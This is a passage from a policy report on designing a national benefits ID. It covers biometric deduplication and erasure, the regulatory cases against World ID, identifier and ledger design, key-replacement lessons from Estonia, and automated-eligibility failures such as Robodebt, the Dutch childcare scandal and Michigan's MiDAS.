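Deduplication weakens several of these protections. Renewability and unlinkability work best when each person has a separate key or transform, so that the system can replace one template without changing the rest. But to check a newcomer against a register of 10 million such templates, the system would have to transform the new scan 10 million times and keep all 10 million secrets ready to use. Most deployers will prefer one secret for the whole register, and its theft would affect everyone. A vendor that advertises "cancelable" templates should say whether it can cancel one person's template in a system that also deduplicates.

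### When images are worth keeping

Keeping images makes the deployer's commitments easier to undo. A ministry that changes vendors can use them to compute new templates in days instead of recalling 10 million people to enroll again. Staff also need images to review possible duplicates. According to the Bavarian decision, World offered users who let it keep their images a similar benefit, which was that they would not have to visit a scanner again if the algorithm changed.

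The benefit goes mainly to the deployer, though, while the person in the picture bears most of the risk. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which manages records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people. It first said the stolen data included 1.1 million people's fingerprints, then raised the figure to 5.6 million that September. The agency said thieves had limited ways to misuse fingerprints at the time, but acknowledged this could change as technology improved.

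The government could offer the victims credit monitoring, and Congress extended their identity protection coverage to 2026. That coverage can help an employee fight a fraudulent loan, but it does nothing for an intelligence officer whose fingerprints might later be scanned while crossing a border under another name. The revised count is also a warning to deployers, because for months the agency did not know how many of its fingerprint records had been stolen.

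A deployer can get some of the benefit of images without a permanent central store. It can keep them for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while staff settle disputed duplicates, and then delete them. It can also give each person an encrypted copy to bring back if the software changes. The deployer would still have to rescan the minority who lose their copies. For the benefits ID, if a fifth of people had lost theirs, rescanning those 2 million would take 40 working days at 50,000 a day.

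### World ID and its iris codes

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the most thoroughly documented attempt to keep a biometric register without recording people's names. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity builds it. To register, a person visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their face and irises. Software checks that the person is real and is not wearing a patterned contact lens, then computes an iris code. The system compares this code with every code it already holds. If it finds no match, it registers the person, who receives some of World's cryptocurrency.

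The person's phone holds a secret key. The matching public key goes on a blockchain, but the iris code does not. When a website checks whether a visitor is human, the phone proves that its key is among the registered ones without revealing which one.

From the launch on 24 July 2023 until 14 May 2024, the operator stored the iris codes unprotected. For most of that time, users could not delete them. The operator asked for consent to calculate a new code and compare it with the others, but it relied on its own "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud to store the code and compare it with those of later users. The Bavarian authority found that a user could withdraw consent only between ticking the box and standing in front of the Orb, which might be a few minutes.

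In May 2024 the operator split each code between two companies, Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and a subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation, which ran the project. It said it had deleted the original codes. Users had been able to delete their codes for about five weeks that spring, but after the split the foundation argued that the pieces were not personal data, so it had no duty to delete them on request.

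### The Bavarian orders

The Bavarian Data Protection Authority had jurisdiction because the foundation's only European office was in Bavaria. In December 2024 it reprimanded the foundation for the unprotected storage and ordered it to:

- erase the pieces collected up to 13 December 2024 through its European operation, within a week;
- let users delete their data, within a month;
- get explicit consent for keeping and comparing codes, within two months;
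- stop storing and comparing the pieces until it had done the last two.

The authority issued the same orders for the original codes, in case the foundation had not really deleted them. The penalties for disobeying all of the orders would total 440,000 euros. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World raised 52.5 million dollars in a token sale in July 2026, and the penalties would be roughly 1 per cent of that amount. The authority also kept the option of a separate fine.

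World appealed and asked the courts to rule on whether its technology makes the data anonymous under European law. The deadlines all run from the day the decision becomes final, so the appeal delayed them all, including the one-week deadline for erasure. Meanwhile the project has grown. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools for banks. In October 2026, World opened its human-verification service for Zoom calls to all of Zoom's business customers and offered to put Orbs in clients' offices, Torpey reports. An Orb at work raises another problem with consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse an employer's request.

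### Are the pieces still personal data?

Most of the legal dispute is about this question. The foundation argued that neither the codes nor the pieces identify anyone, because it holds no names and wants to know only that a visitor is a new human being. It added that outsiders could not recreate a code from an ordinary photo without an Orb and its private algorithm. It had also forbidden the two companies to combine their pieces, with a contractual penalty if they did.

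The authority replied that both companies had to follow the foundation's instructions, and that the foundation could change those instructions or waive the penalty. The two companies also used the same cloud provider, Amazon. In this first version of the split system, the system still sent each new scan to both companies as an unprotected code before splitting it.

Regardless of those details, the authority's most important point was that data which picks one person out of millions, and leads to a decision about her, is personal data whether or not a name is attached. The system uses the pieces in this way when it recognises a returning person and turns her away, even if nobody ever recombines them. The authority's reasoning is persuasive because the register exists to recognise individuals.

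The foundation's case has become somewhat stronger since the Bavarian decision, which accepted that the answer might differ if an independent organisation held some of the pieces on its own authority. The company has now recruited outside organisations, including universities, to hold them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the identifying details removed is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. It depends on whether the holder could reasonably identify the person. The ruling could help a university that holds one meaningless piece, but it helps much less with the system as a whole, which still recognises people.

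### Spain, Kenya and other countries

In March 2024, Spain ordered World to stop collecting data. In January 2026, Tools for Humanity told the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) that it would start again in February with a new site in Barcelona. It said users would keep their own biometric images, a newer form of split processing would make data anonymous as soon as it left the Orb, and rewards would be services instead of tokens. Tools for Humanity's German company had also taken over responsibility for Spanish users' data from the foundation.

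The agency responded in February with a formal warning that the plan might break the law. It thought the iris code could still be biometric data, because the company used it to check that a person had not registered before. The company's risk assessments did not settle whether the scheme was necessary and proportionate, including whether a non-biometric alternative would be enough. The agency also found that the privacy documents stated neither the legal basis for using biometric data nor how people could exercise their rights. The warning was a precaution and did not itself forbid the relaunch or establish a violation.

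Kenya's government suspended World's enrolment in August 2023, days after large crowds had queued for the tokens at its launch. In May 2025 the High Court gave the operators seven days to delete the biometric data they had collected in Kenya, under the data commissioner's supervision. The court found that they had not carried out an adequate impact assessment, and that offering cryptocurrency had undermined people's consent.

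Authorities elsewhere have objected to different parts of World's scheme. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning faces and irises. Brazil's data protection authority banned payments for scans in January 2025, and Thailand's ordered the deletion of about 1.2 million people's iris data that November. Another deployer could avoid the objections to payment and poor information, which concern how World enrolled people. The Bavarian objection to permanent storage applies to any register meant to admit each person only once.

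### Remembering who has registered

Suppose a woman deletes her registration and comes back the next day. If the system treats her as a new user, she can register again. If it recognizes her, it must still hold something that distinguishes her from a new user, so the deletion was incomplete. No encryption can resolve this conflict between full deletion and preventing repeat registration, because encryption changes only how the data is stored.

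The foundation's best argument against erasure on demand is that it would let people evade bans. A fraudster banned from a website could delete his code, register again and return as someone new, which would harm the site's honest users. The foundation considers keeping the code a small burden compared with the protection it gives everyone, since people join voluntarily and the check reveals almost nothing about them.

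The Bavarian authority's best argument is about how long the risks last. Someone can register at 18 and live for another 80 years, so the authority considered risks up to the year 2100, including future governments that might demand access. People such as dissidents sometimes need to conceal who they are, and an iris scan could identify them even if they gave a false name. The authority also cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even police fighting crime may not keep biometric data without limit, and it saw no reason to allow a private company more.

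It also questioned whether the foundation needed to keep everyone's code. If people can delete a code only by giving up the World ID that goes with it, each person still has at most one valid ID at any time. To preserve bans, the system could check before each deletion whether any connected website had blocked the user, and keep the code only if one had. If 100,000 people asked to leave in a year and websites had blocked 2 per cent of them, the system would keep 2,000 codes and delete 98,000.

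This is a good answer, but it still lets one person open several accounts. A man could open an account on a social network, delete his ID, register again and open a second account, without ever holding two IDs at once. If he did this every month, he could have 12 accounts by the end of the year. Websites could prevent this by asking for fresh proof each month, since only the newest ID would still work. That would be less convenient for users, and the operator would need a reliable way to cancel the right ID when it deletes a code, which is harder in a system that deliberately avoids linking the two.

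Deployers should therefore decide whether they need to promise that nobody registering has ever registered before, or just that nobody has two valid registrations now. Only the second promise is compatible with erasing biometric data.

### Split codes, expiry dates and BioBind

Split codes make theft much harder, and a deployer that has to keep templates should consider them. But they do not resolve the conflict, because a register of split codes can still be used to recognise everyone in it. Even with perfect cryptography, police who forced a dissident to look into an Orb could find out whether she had registered.

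Expiry dates help more, because if every code and its ID lapse after five years, people who lose interest are removed from the register without having to ask. The Bavarian authority thought temporary storage would be enough to protect World's sign-up payments. It reasoned that, with the token worth about 2 dollars, few people would make a living from repeat registration if they had to wait before signing up again. But users receive more than one token, and the price can rise, so an operator would have to review the storage period regularly.

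Expiry also creates work and a new risk of exclusion. For the benefits ID, a five-year limit would mean renewing 2 million registrations a year, which would take the centres 40 working days. Someone too ill to attend could lose her income unless the ministry extended her registration or visited her at home. The system would still always hold a code that could be stolen for people who keep renewing, and expiry does not remove copies that have already been stolen.

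BioBind, which three researchers at Shenzhen University published in November 2026, addresses a different weakness by ensuring that the template the system checks, the one it stores and the one behind the credential all come from the same scan. Otherwise, a cheat could have her real face checked and then submit a blank template for storage, so the system would not recognise her if she registered again. She could also start two enrolments at once. The system would find no match for either, because neither template was in the register when it searched. BioBind blocks this by cancelling an enrolment if the register has grown since the search.

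All this helps the system retain biometric data but not delete it. The register in BioBind "only grows". When an operator revokes a credential, the template stays, so the same person cannot pass the duplicate check again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deletion would require changes to the protocol. One reason is that the protocol detects new entries by counting them. If the operator deleted one template and added another during a search, the total would be the same and the system would miss the change. Engineers could fix that by numbering every change instead, but they would still have to decide whether someone whose template was deleted may register again.

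The tests of BioBind also show how imperfect the memory can be. Wang and colleagues used a face-matching model from 2018 and set it to wrongly match about one pair of strangers in 10,000. When 98 volunteers changed their expression, covered part of their face or turned their head by up to 30 degrees, it missed 1.8 per cent of repeat enrolments. With ordinary photos from the web, it missed about 17 per cent. A setting strict enough to keep false alarms manageable in a register of a million people would miss more than 60 per cent. Newer face models and iris scans do much better, and the prototype simulated parts of the system. A deployer should still measure how much repeat registration stored faces would prevent before deciding to keep them forever.

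The ministry uses the benefits ID for monthly payments, so it needs only the weaker promise. When someone leaves the scheme, the ministry can cancel her credential and delete her template at the end of the month, after her last payment, so that she cannot re-register and claim twice in the same month. With a one-off disaster grant, anyone who could delete her record and re-register could collect the grant again, so the ministry can keep every template until the grant closes and the appeals are over, and then delete them all.

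## Choosing identifiers and what to write to a permanent ledger

After deciding what biometric data to keep, a deployer still has to choose the number that links a person's records and decide whether to write anything about that person to a permanent ledger. The benefits ID plan uses one lifelong number for all 200 relying parties and records every credential next to that number on an immutable ledger. The ministry can avoid most of the problems this would cause, but only before launch.

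### One number or many

If a woman has one lifelong number, her bank, clinic and benefits office all file her under it. With service-specific identifiers, each uses a different number for her and cannot work out the numbers the others use.

The difference matters most after a leak. Thieves who steal files from both the bank and the clinic can join them on a shared number in seconds and find out which borrowers have HIV. With 200 relying parties, thieves could join 19,900 pairs of files this way. A shared number is also harder to replace, because all 200 parties have to change their records even if only one clinic lost its file.

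Palakodety (2025), in *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, argues that AI has made lifelong ID numbers shared across institutions unsafe and that governments should phase them out. Governments introduced these numbers expecting that a few trusted institutions would hold them, that linking files would need consent or a court order, and that few outsiders could link files at scale. Palakodety thinks none of this still holds. Laws make employers, banks and hospitals collect the numbers, and cheap software can read them off scanned handwritten forms and match them across huge collections of documents. Language models can also memorise the numbers from their training data and repeat them. Nobody can reliably remove a memorised number without retraining the model, or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

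The point about linking is stronger than the one about memorisation. The article is a position paper with no new experiments, and a criminal who wants someone's number would usually find it easier to buy a leaked file than to extract the number from a model.

But easy linking also makes service-specific identifiers less effective, because files share other details that can be used to match them. A country of 10 million people has about 58,000 combinations of sex and date of birth, or roughly 170 people for each. If the files also place each person in one of 100 districts, each combination fits fewer than two people on average. Service-specific identifiers therefore work much better if the relying parties also hold fewer details.

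### Palakodety's replacement

Palakodety proposes a design in which people generate their own identifiers. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that software can compute from any piece of data but that nobody can feasibly reverse.

1. A person's phone generates a large set of unrelated identifiers. It hashes them, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one code remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last code is its root.
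2. The phone sends only the root to a coordinator, such as the ministry. The coordinator keeps one list of valid roots and another of revoked ones, and publishes a single code that summarises each list.
3. When a clinic asks for a number, the person gives it one of her identifiers, which can look like an ordinary ID number. Her phone adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the identifier belongs to some valid, unrevoked root without revealing which.

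The clinic can check the proof offline, so the ministry does not learn that she went there. Palakodety concedes that the design needs a phone or similar device rather than a plain card, that people without technical skills will struggle to keep their secrets safe, and that old and new identifiers remain linkable until every service has switched.

A benefits office would also have to stop people from claiming twice. The proof shows that an identifier belongs to someone valid, but not that she hasn't already claimed under another of her identifiers, so the office would have to require one fixed identifier per person. The phone could compute it from a secret and the office's name, which would give the same person the same number there every time. The ministry would also have to make sure that nobody registered two roots, which again requires deduplication.

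### Why offices want a stable number

People change their names, move house and share names with strangers. A stable number lets a hospital find the allergy record of a patient who arrives unconscious, lets one death notice stop every payment, and helps a correction reach all the files that contain the error. Without one, offices match people by name and date of birth, which makes someone with a common name more likely to lose a pension because of another person's income.

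Most of these benefits require a number that stays the same within each service, but only some require services to share it. The ministry could therefore keep one internal number and use a secret key to compute a different one for each relying party. When a hospital has a good reason to ask the benefits office about a patient, the ministry would translate the hospital's number for that patient into the benefits office's number and log the request. Palakodety mentions Germany's identity card, which supports pseudonyms for separate services, and India's temporary virtual IDs as partial solutions of this kind.

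| Design | Who can link a person's records by number | After one relying party leaks its file | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifelong number | Anyone with two files | All 200 have to change the number | Leaks add up over a lifetime |
| Numbers the ministry computes for each service | The ministry, or a thief with its key | One relying party changes its numbers | The ministry has to handle every exchange |
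| Identifiers the person generates | The person | She switches to a new one | Offices can't find her records without her |

The middle option probably suits the benefits ID best. It doesn't protect people from the ministry itself, but it works with paper cards and lets the ministry replace numbers after a leak.

### What a ledger entry can contain

The ministry plans to write numbers to the ledger, where they will stay even after every office has stopped using them. How much harm this does depends on the form of the entries.

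| Entry | What others can learn from it | What remains after the deployer deletes its own files |
|---|---|---|
| Name, ID number or other personal data | Everything in the entry | Everything in the entry |
| Encrypted personal data | Nothing without the key | Data that anyone can read if they kept the key or later break the encryption |
| Plain hash of an ID number | The number, by guessing | The same |
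| Hash of the number plus a long secret | Nothing without the secret | A code nobody can link to her, as long as the hash function holds |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | Nothing | A code that fits every possible value |
| Issuer's public key | Which organisation signs credentials | A key that was always meant to be public |
| Revocation list | Who has lost a credential, if others can trace the entries | A history of every cancellation |

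Hashing, which vendors often present as a way to hide an ID number, fails when the number is easy to guess. Suppose the ministry publishes the hash of 40217385. Nobody can reverse the hash, but there are only 100 million eight-digit numbers, and a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second can find the match by trying them all in a tenth of a second. Adding the date of birth before hashing raises the time to about 49 minutes. Adding a random 128-bit secret instead raises it to about 10³⁰ years, provided the ministry keeps the secret off the ledger.

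The same weakness could affect a move to Palakodety's system, which lets people derive new identifiers from their old number. Unless the phone also mixes in a secret, anyone who knows the old number can compute all the new identifiers.

A commitment lets the ministry fix a value now and reveal it later, without being able to change it in between. In a toy version, the ministry commits to the value 5 by picking a random number, 4, and calculating 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592. It divides this by 23 and publishes only the remainder, 16. But 2⁶ × 3⁸ = 419,904 also leaves 16, and each of the other values from 0 to 10 can do the same with the right random number. Someone who sees only the 16 therefore learns nothing about the 5, however fast their computer. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, so the ministry can't feasibly find another value and random number that give the same result, and pretend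 later that it had committed to 6. A large quantum computer could find them, so the commitment might one day stop working as evidence, but the original value would still be hidden.

Revocation lists need care because each cancellation is about a person, even if the list contains no names. The ministry could give every credential a position in a string of 10 million ones and zeros (1.25 megabytes) and change a digit to cancel a credential. If it signs a new copy each day and posts it on an ordinary website, relying parties can check the list and no official history builds up. A permanent ledger would keep every past version, so anyone who learned a person's position could look up when the ministry had cancelled or restored their credential.

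### Records that officials cannot rewrite

The best reason to make a record permanent is that the official in charge of it may want to delete it. A government that decided to strip a minority group of citizenship could delete its members' entries and claim they had never registered. It would also control the backups, and perhaps the courts. If computers in other countries held copies, the government could not destroy the evidence. In Jharkhand, where the state gave conflicting totals for the ration cards it had cancelled, a permanent, dated record of each cancellation could have settled the number.

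There is also a case for shared infrastructure that no single organisation runs. The Ethereum Foundation's *Designing for sovereignty* (2026) argues that public services have to outlast contracts and political cycles, and that relying on one operator puts continued access to records at risk. The foundation promotes the Ethereum blockchain, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but dependence on a single operator is a real problem.

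A ledger proves only what officials wrote, and they can write something false or refuse to register someone. A permanent public record that identified the members of a minority would also help a government that wanted to find them.

A tamper-evident log gives much of the same protection and still allows deletion. The ministry keeps personal records in an ordinary database and computes a cryptographic commitment to each one. Every evening it combines the day's commitments and the previous day's root into a new Merkle root, which it sends to outside bodies such as a court, a university and a foreign archive. A root is 32 bytes, so twenty years of them take up about 234 kilobytes. If an official later alters a record, it will no longer match the roots that the outside bodies hold. When someone has a right to deletion, the ministry erases her record and the random number used in its commitment,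 and logs the reason. The commitment stays, but nobody can learn anything about the record from it.

The log reveals tampering but does not prevent it. If officials unlawfully erase a record, the remaining commitment shows that a record existed but not what it said. The ministry can reduce this risk by giving each person a signed copy of her record, along with the random number and the hashes that connect it to the root. For 10 million records, each person needs only 24 hashes. She could then prove her registration to any court that had kept the root. People lose papers and phones, so an ombudsman might hold a second copy for a limited time.

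The outside bodies also have to compare roots with each other, or the ministry could send them different ones. If no outside body is safe from the government, the ministry's designers could publish the daily root on a public blockchain as well. That would make the evidence permanent without putting personal records on the ledger.

### European guidance on erasure

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also prefers to keep personal data off the ledger. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, first adopted in April 2025 and finalized in July 2026, require deployers to plan for erasure before they build. Technical impossibility is not an excuse. A deployer that can't delete an entry has to make it anonymous by deleting everything off the ledger that could connect it to a person.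 If that won't work either, the deployer should not write personal data to the ledger. A deployer that ignored the problem at the design stage may have to delete the whole blockchain.

The guidelines strongly discourage writing plain personal data to a ledger and treat encrypted and hashed data as still personal. They are more favourable to perfectly hiding commitments, which become useless once the deployer deletes the original data and the random number. One passage lists hashes that include a secret among the better options when a deployer has to write something, but another advises against recording hashed personal data at all, so a commitment is the more cautious choice.

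Some public registers may need to last as long as the blockchain does. The EDPB allows identifiable data in such cases if the purpose justifies it and the deployer has assessed and reduced the risks. A deployer can sometimes correct an error with a later entry that cancels the first, although both stay visible.

During the consultation, some respondents argued that a blockchain's immutability overrides data protection law, or that decentralised systems should be exempt. The EDPB (2026) calls these views misinterpretations in its report on the responses. Its changes to the text were mostly clarifications, and it kept its preference for permissioned blockchains, in which a known authority decides who may take part, because they make it easier to identify who is responsible. That preference is a disadvantage for anyone who wants protection from officials, since the authority may be the government.

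The guidelines also warn that blockchains "do not allow for a gradual adoption", because there is no standard way to delete entries and withdraw. If the ministry piloted its ledger with 500,000 people and then dropped the idea, their entries would remain, so the pilot should use records of invented people.

### Sovrin and Bhutan

A permanent record can also lose its operator. A non-profit foundation governed Sovrin, a public ledger for digital identity, and organisations called stewards ran its computers. In February 2025, after seven years, the Sovrin Foundation (2025) announced that it would probably shut the ledger down by the end of March. Use had declined, stewards took little part in governance, and the trustees faced a $2 million debt from the previous board. The state of Utah dissolved the foundation that May at the trustees' request.

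The ledger survived. By January 2026 the company Trinsic was maintaining it as a read-only archive, and the Sovrin Foundation (2026) said that it could in theory be reactivated. While it is read-only, people can still read every old entry, but an issuer can't replace a stolen key or record that a credential is no longer valid. Any mistake about someone in those entries would stay public, and nobody could add a correction.

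Bhutan's national digital identity has changed ledgers twice in a few years. It moved from Hyperledger Indy to Polygon in 2024, according to *Bhutan NDI upgrades to faster, cheaper, and more efficient Polygon Blockchain* (2024), a report by the national broadcaster, BBS. Officials wanted lower transaction costs and a more widely used network. They also replaced the system's underlying software, which its developers had stopped supporting. In October 2025 the government announced that it had connected the system to Ethereum and would move fully by early 2026. In BBS's *HRH Gyalsey Jigme Namgyel Wangchuck graces event announcing successful integration of NDI* (2025), the head of the government's technology agency said he expected better security, and the head of the state investment company said he hoped to attract developers.

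The moves were manageable partly because the ledger held little data. People keep their credentials in their own digital wallets. The shared registries contain organisations' identifiers, issuers' public keys and the formats of credentials, according to ToIP Foundation's *Bhutan NDI (National Digital Identity) & ToIP Digital Trust Ecosystems* (2024). A government can copy these entries to a new ledger and tell relying parties where to look. If the registry had held personal details, the move to Ethereum would have left a copy of them on Polygon, which Bhutan does not control.

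### Estonia's key replacement

A system is much easier to repair when the faulty part can be replaced, as Estonia's ID cards show. Each card contains a private key, which the holder uses to sign documents and log in to services, and the state certifies the matching public key. On 30 August 2017, researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) of a flaw in the chips of cards issued since October 2014. An attacker could eventually calculate the private key from the public one, then impersonate the holder or decrypt their documents (RIA, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability*, 2018). The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

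*Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (Schneier, 2017) quotes an official as saying that the authority first restricted access to the database of public keys. This made an attack harder while engineers wrote an update. A system that puts each user's public key on a blockchain, as World ID does, cannot restrict access to the keys in this way.

In early November, about nine weeks after the warning, Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Cardholders could renew the certificates from their own computers and keep the same card. A month later, about 330,000 cards had the update, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). By the end of March 2018 the total had reached 494,000, or 95 per cent of the cards that people used electronically, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The state then revoked the certificates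 of almost 300,000 other cards, which remained valid as physical ID. RIA knew of no case of misuse.

The repair took seven months and still missed people. If 494,000 was 95 per cent, about 26,000 people who had used their cards electronically could no longer do so. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes a separate manufacturing fault that put corrupted public keys into certificates, one of which led to the recovery of a private key. A deployer should expect to replace keys more than once, and should practise doing it.

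### Data already published under ageing cryptography

New keys protect future signatures and messages, but not an encrypted document that someone has already copied, because the copy still opens with the old key. If an attacker works out that key in 2040, they can read a document from 2017.

A deployer can re-encrypt its own database with a stronger method and delete the old version, but it can't do this on a public ledger, where strangers hold copies. The EDPB warns that even perfect encryption will become outdated if the blockchain lasts indefinitely. If a given method had a 1 per cent chance of being broken each year, the chance of a break would be about 5 per cent over five years and 55 per cent over 80 years. Nobody knows the true rate, but a record that has to stay secret for a lifetime needs far stronger encryption than a payment that matters for a month.

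Permanence helps with old signatures. An attacker who can forge signatures can also backdate them. A dated entry in a log or ledger can show that the genuine document existed before the signature method was broken, as long as the hash function protecting the entry is still secure. This is another reason to publish commitments and keep the documents elsewhere.

Quantum computers are the best-known threat to the public-key methods now in use, and governments are moving to replacements. In August 2024, NIST published the two main US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. No known attack breaks either standard, but nobody can promise this will still be true in 50 years.

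Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in 2025 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. The EDPB tells blockchain deployers to assess the risk from quantum computers at the design stage and periodically afterwards. Where the risk justifies it, they should also plan how to strengthen the encryption or move to another technology.

To make the move for the benefits ID, the ministry would have to create new signing keys, reissue credentials and re-encrypt the database. If it had also put encrypted records on a public ledger, it could only hope that nobody broke the old encryption method while the people in those records were alive.

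## Making automated eligibility decisions correctable

An eligibility score is far easier to change than a ledger entry, but someone can still lose her home because of a wrong score before anyone corrects it.

### From a flag to an eviction

Suppose the benefits ID ministry pays a woman 100 dollars a week, and its software flags her claim because the income file lists a stranger's wages as hers. The dates in the table are invented, but real people have suffered each of these kinds of harm.

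| When | What happens | What it takes to correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Software flags the claim | A caseworker clears the flag |
| **Days 2–14** | **The ministry writes to her, and a caseworker checks her reply** | **Half an hour's work. This is the last point at which correction is cheap** |
| Day 15 | The ministry stops her payments and demands past ones back | Arrears, a refund and the interest on whatever she borrowed |
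| Day 16 | An overnight file copies the flag to the tax office, the housing office and a bank | A separate correction at each, and at anyone they have told |
| Month 3 | Her landlord evicts her | Another home, if she can find one she can afford |
| Month 6 | She falls ill, and social workers take her children into care | Nothing the ministry can pay for |
| Month 12 | She wins her appeal | About 5,000 dollars in arrears |

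If a ministry wrongly flags a woman as ineligible but doesn't stop her payments until day 14, it can easily correct the error before then because nothing outside the ministry has changed. After that, it can repay her but can't undo what she did to get by without the money. If the ministry shares unchecked flags with other organizations overnight, the error becomes harder to correct from day 1, even if it keeps paying her.

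### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Beach (2026) describes how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court ruling that approved compensation for the scheme's victims. Software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what she had reported to the benefits agency for each fortnight. If the two differed, she had to explain why or owe a debt. The government collected these debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

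Suppose a student earns 13,000 dollars from July to December, then claims benefits from January to June while earning nothing. The software spreads her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, counting 500 dollars in each, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported zero. It then calculates that she owes a debt. An expert who wrote a report on averaging explained in The Conversation that the method assumes stable earnings all year, which many people on benefits don't have.

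The government claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. It has admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging, so legally, all of those debts were errors. Some of these people had probably still been overpaid, since the settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum the government collected from them.

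In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the social services department that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. In June 2017, a Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold, according to a Victoria Legal Aid timeline. The scheme was halted in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning.

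Appeals did not stop the Robodebt scheme either. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each ruling cleared only one person's debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the agency identify rulings that raise wider legal problems and refer them to senior officials.

ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that the government had refunded 723.1 million dollars by the end of March 2021. That year's settlement added 112 million, and the 2026 settlement adds up to 548.5 million more. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the halt. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at over 2.4 billion dollars, more than three times what it collected.

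The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and thinks no sum of money could make up for the suffering.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Under this repayment rule, the most damaging one, a family that received 30,000 euros and couldn't account for 200 would owe the full 30,000. Officials also wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

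The tax office also kept a list, known as FSV, of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, Associated Press (2022) reported. The list had no legal basis and much of its data was wrong, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. Being on it raised a family's risk score in the childcare benefits system, as *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* explains. Officials also refused payment arrangements to listed people who had to repay benefits, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. One unchecked suspicion could therefore bring a family more scrutiny and make any resulting debt harder to repay.

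The accountancy firm PwC studied more than 9,000 people on the list and found that officials had stopped the benefits of 750 households for no reason, according to NL Times' *Thousands left in financial uncertainty by Tax office's black list*. Other people lost benefits on the day they were added to the list, without any investigation. The tax office later took only 21 of the 9,000 off the list. It also wrongly rejected up to 15,000 requests for debt restructuring, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported.

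The FSV list and its predecessor lasted about 19 years. The tax office stopped using FSV in early 2020, around the time that journalists revealed it, so little time passed between the public warning and the halt. But until then the list was secret, and the people on it could not find out why they were there or defend themselves.

By March 2025 the state was compensating people on the list, nearly 12,000 of whom officials had monitored for too long, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). Social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, and compensation can't give those families back the years they lost together. A child taken at eight in 2012 would have turned 18 in 2022.

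### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a shortcut much like Australia's. Its MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In many of them, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a quarter and concluded that she was working in weeks for which she claimed benefits. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

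When the state reviewed some of these cases, it found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings made by computer were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). In a review of 28,000 cases, staff had checked 14,454 by May 2017 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Cases based on averaged wages made up 72 per cent of the reversals. Staff reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. The 47.5 per cent therefore counts findings that the agency could not support, and some of those claimants may have broken the rules.

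Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting its computer system decide fraud cases in August 2015, less than two years after the first flags. It did not finish reviewing past cases until August 2017, when it was refunding more than 20.8 million dollars, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Someone flagged in late 2013 could have been officially recorded as a fraudster for nearly four years, and a refund does not make up for a job or loan lost in that time. The agency began replacing the system only in 2022, at a cost of 78 million dollars, according to a letter from its director, Dale (2023).

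### Simple rules and learned models

The errors in Robodebt and MiDAS came from arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand. This kind of error affects everyone in the same position, so a single worked example can reveal it. After correcting the rule, the deployer can rerun it on the old files to find everyone whose result changes.

A learned model takes its weights from past cases, and its faults can be harder to find. The Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The data protection authority fined the tax authorities 2.75 million euros for using applicants' dual nationality, which it called discriminatory, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

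Models can also learn from the office's checking habits. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 2 per cent in each have made a mistake. Officials check 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, so they find 60 mistakes in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on these results without adjusting for the different checking rates will treat the first group as three times as risky. Officials who rely on it will check that group even more, and the next version will learn from those checks.

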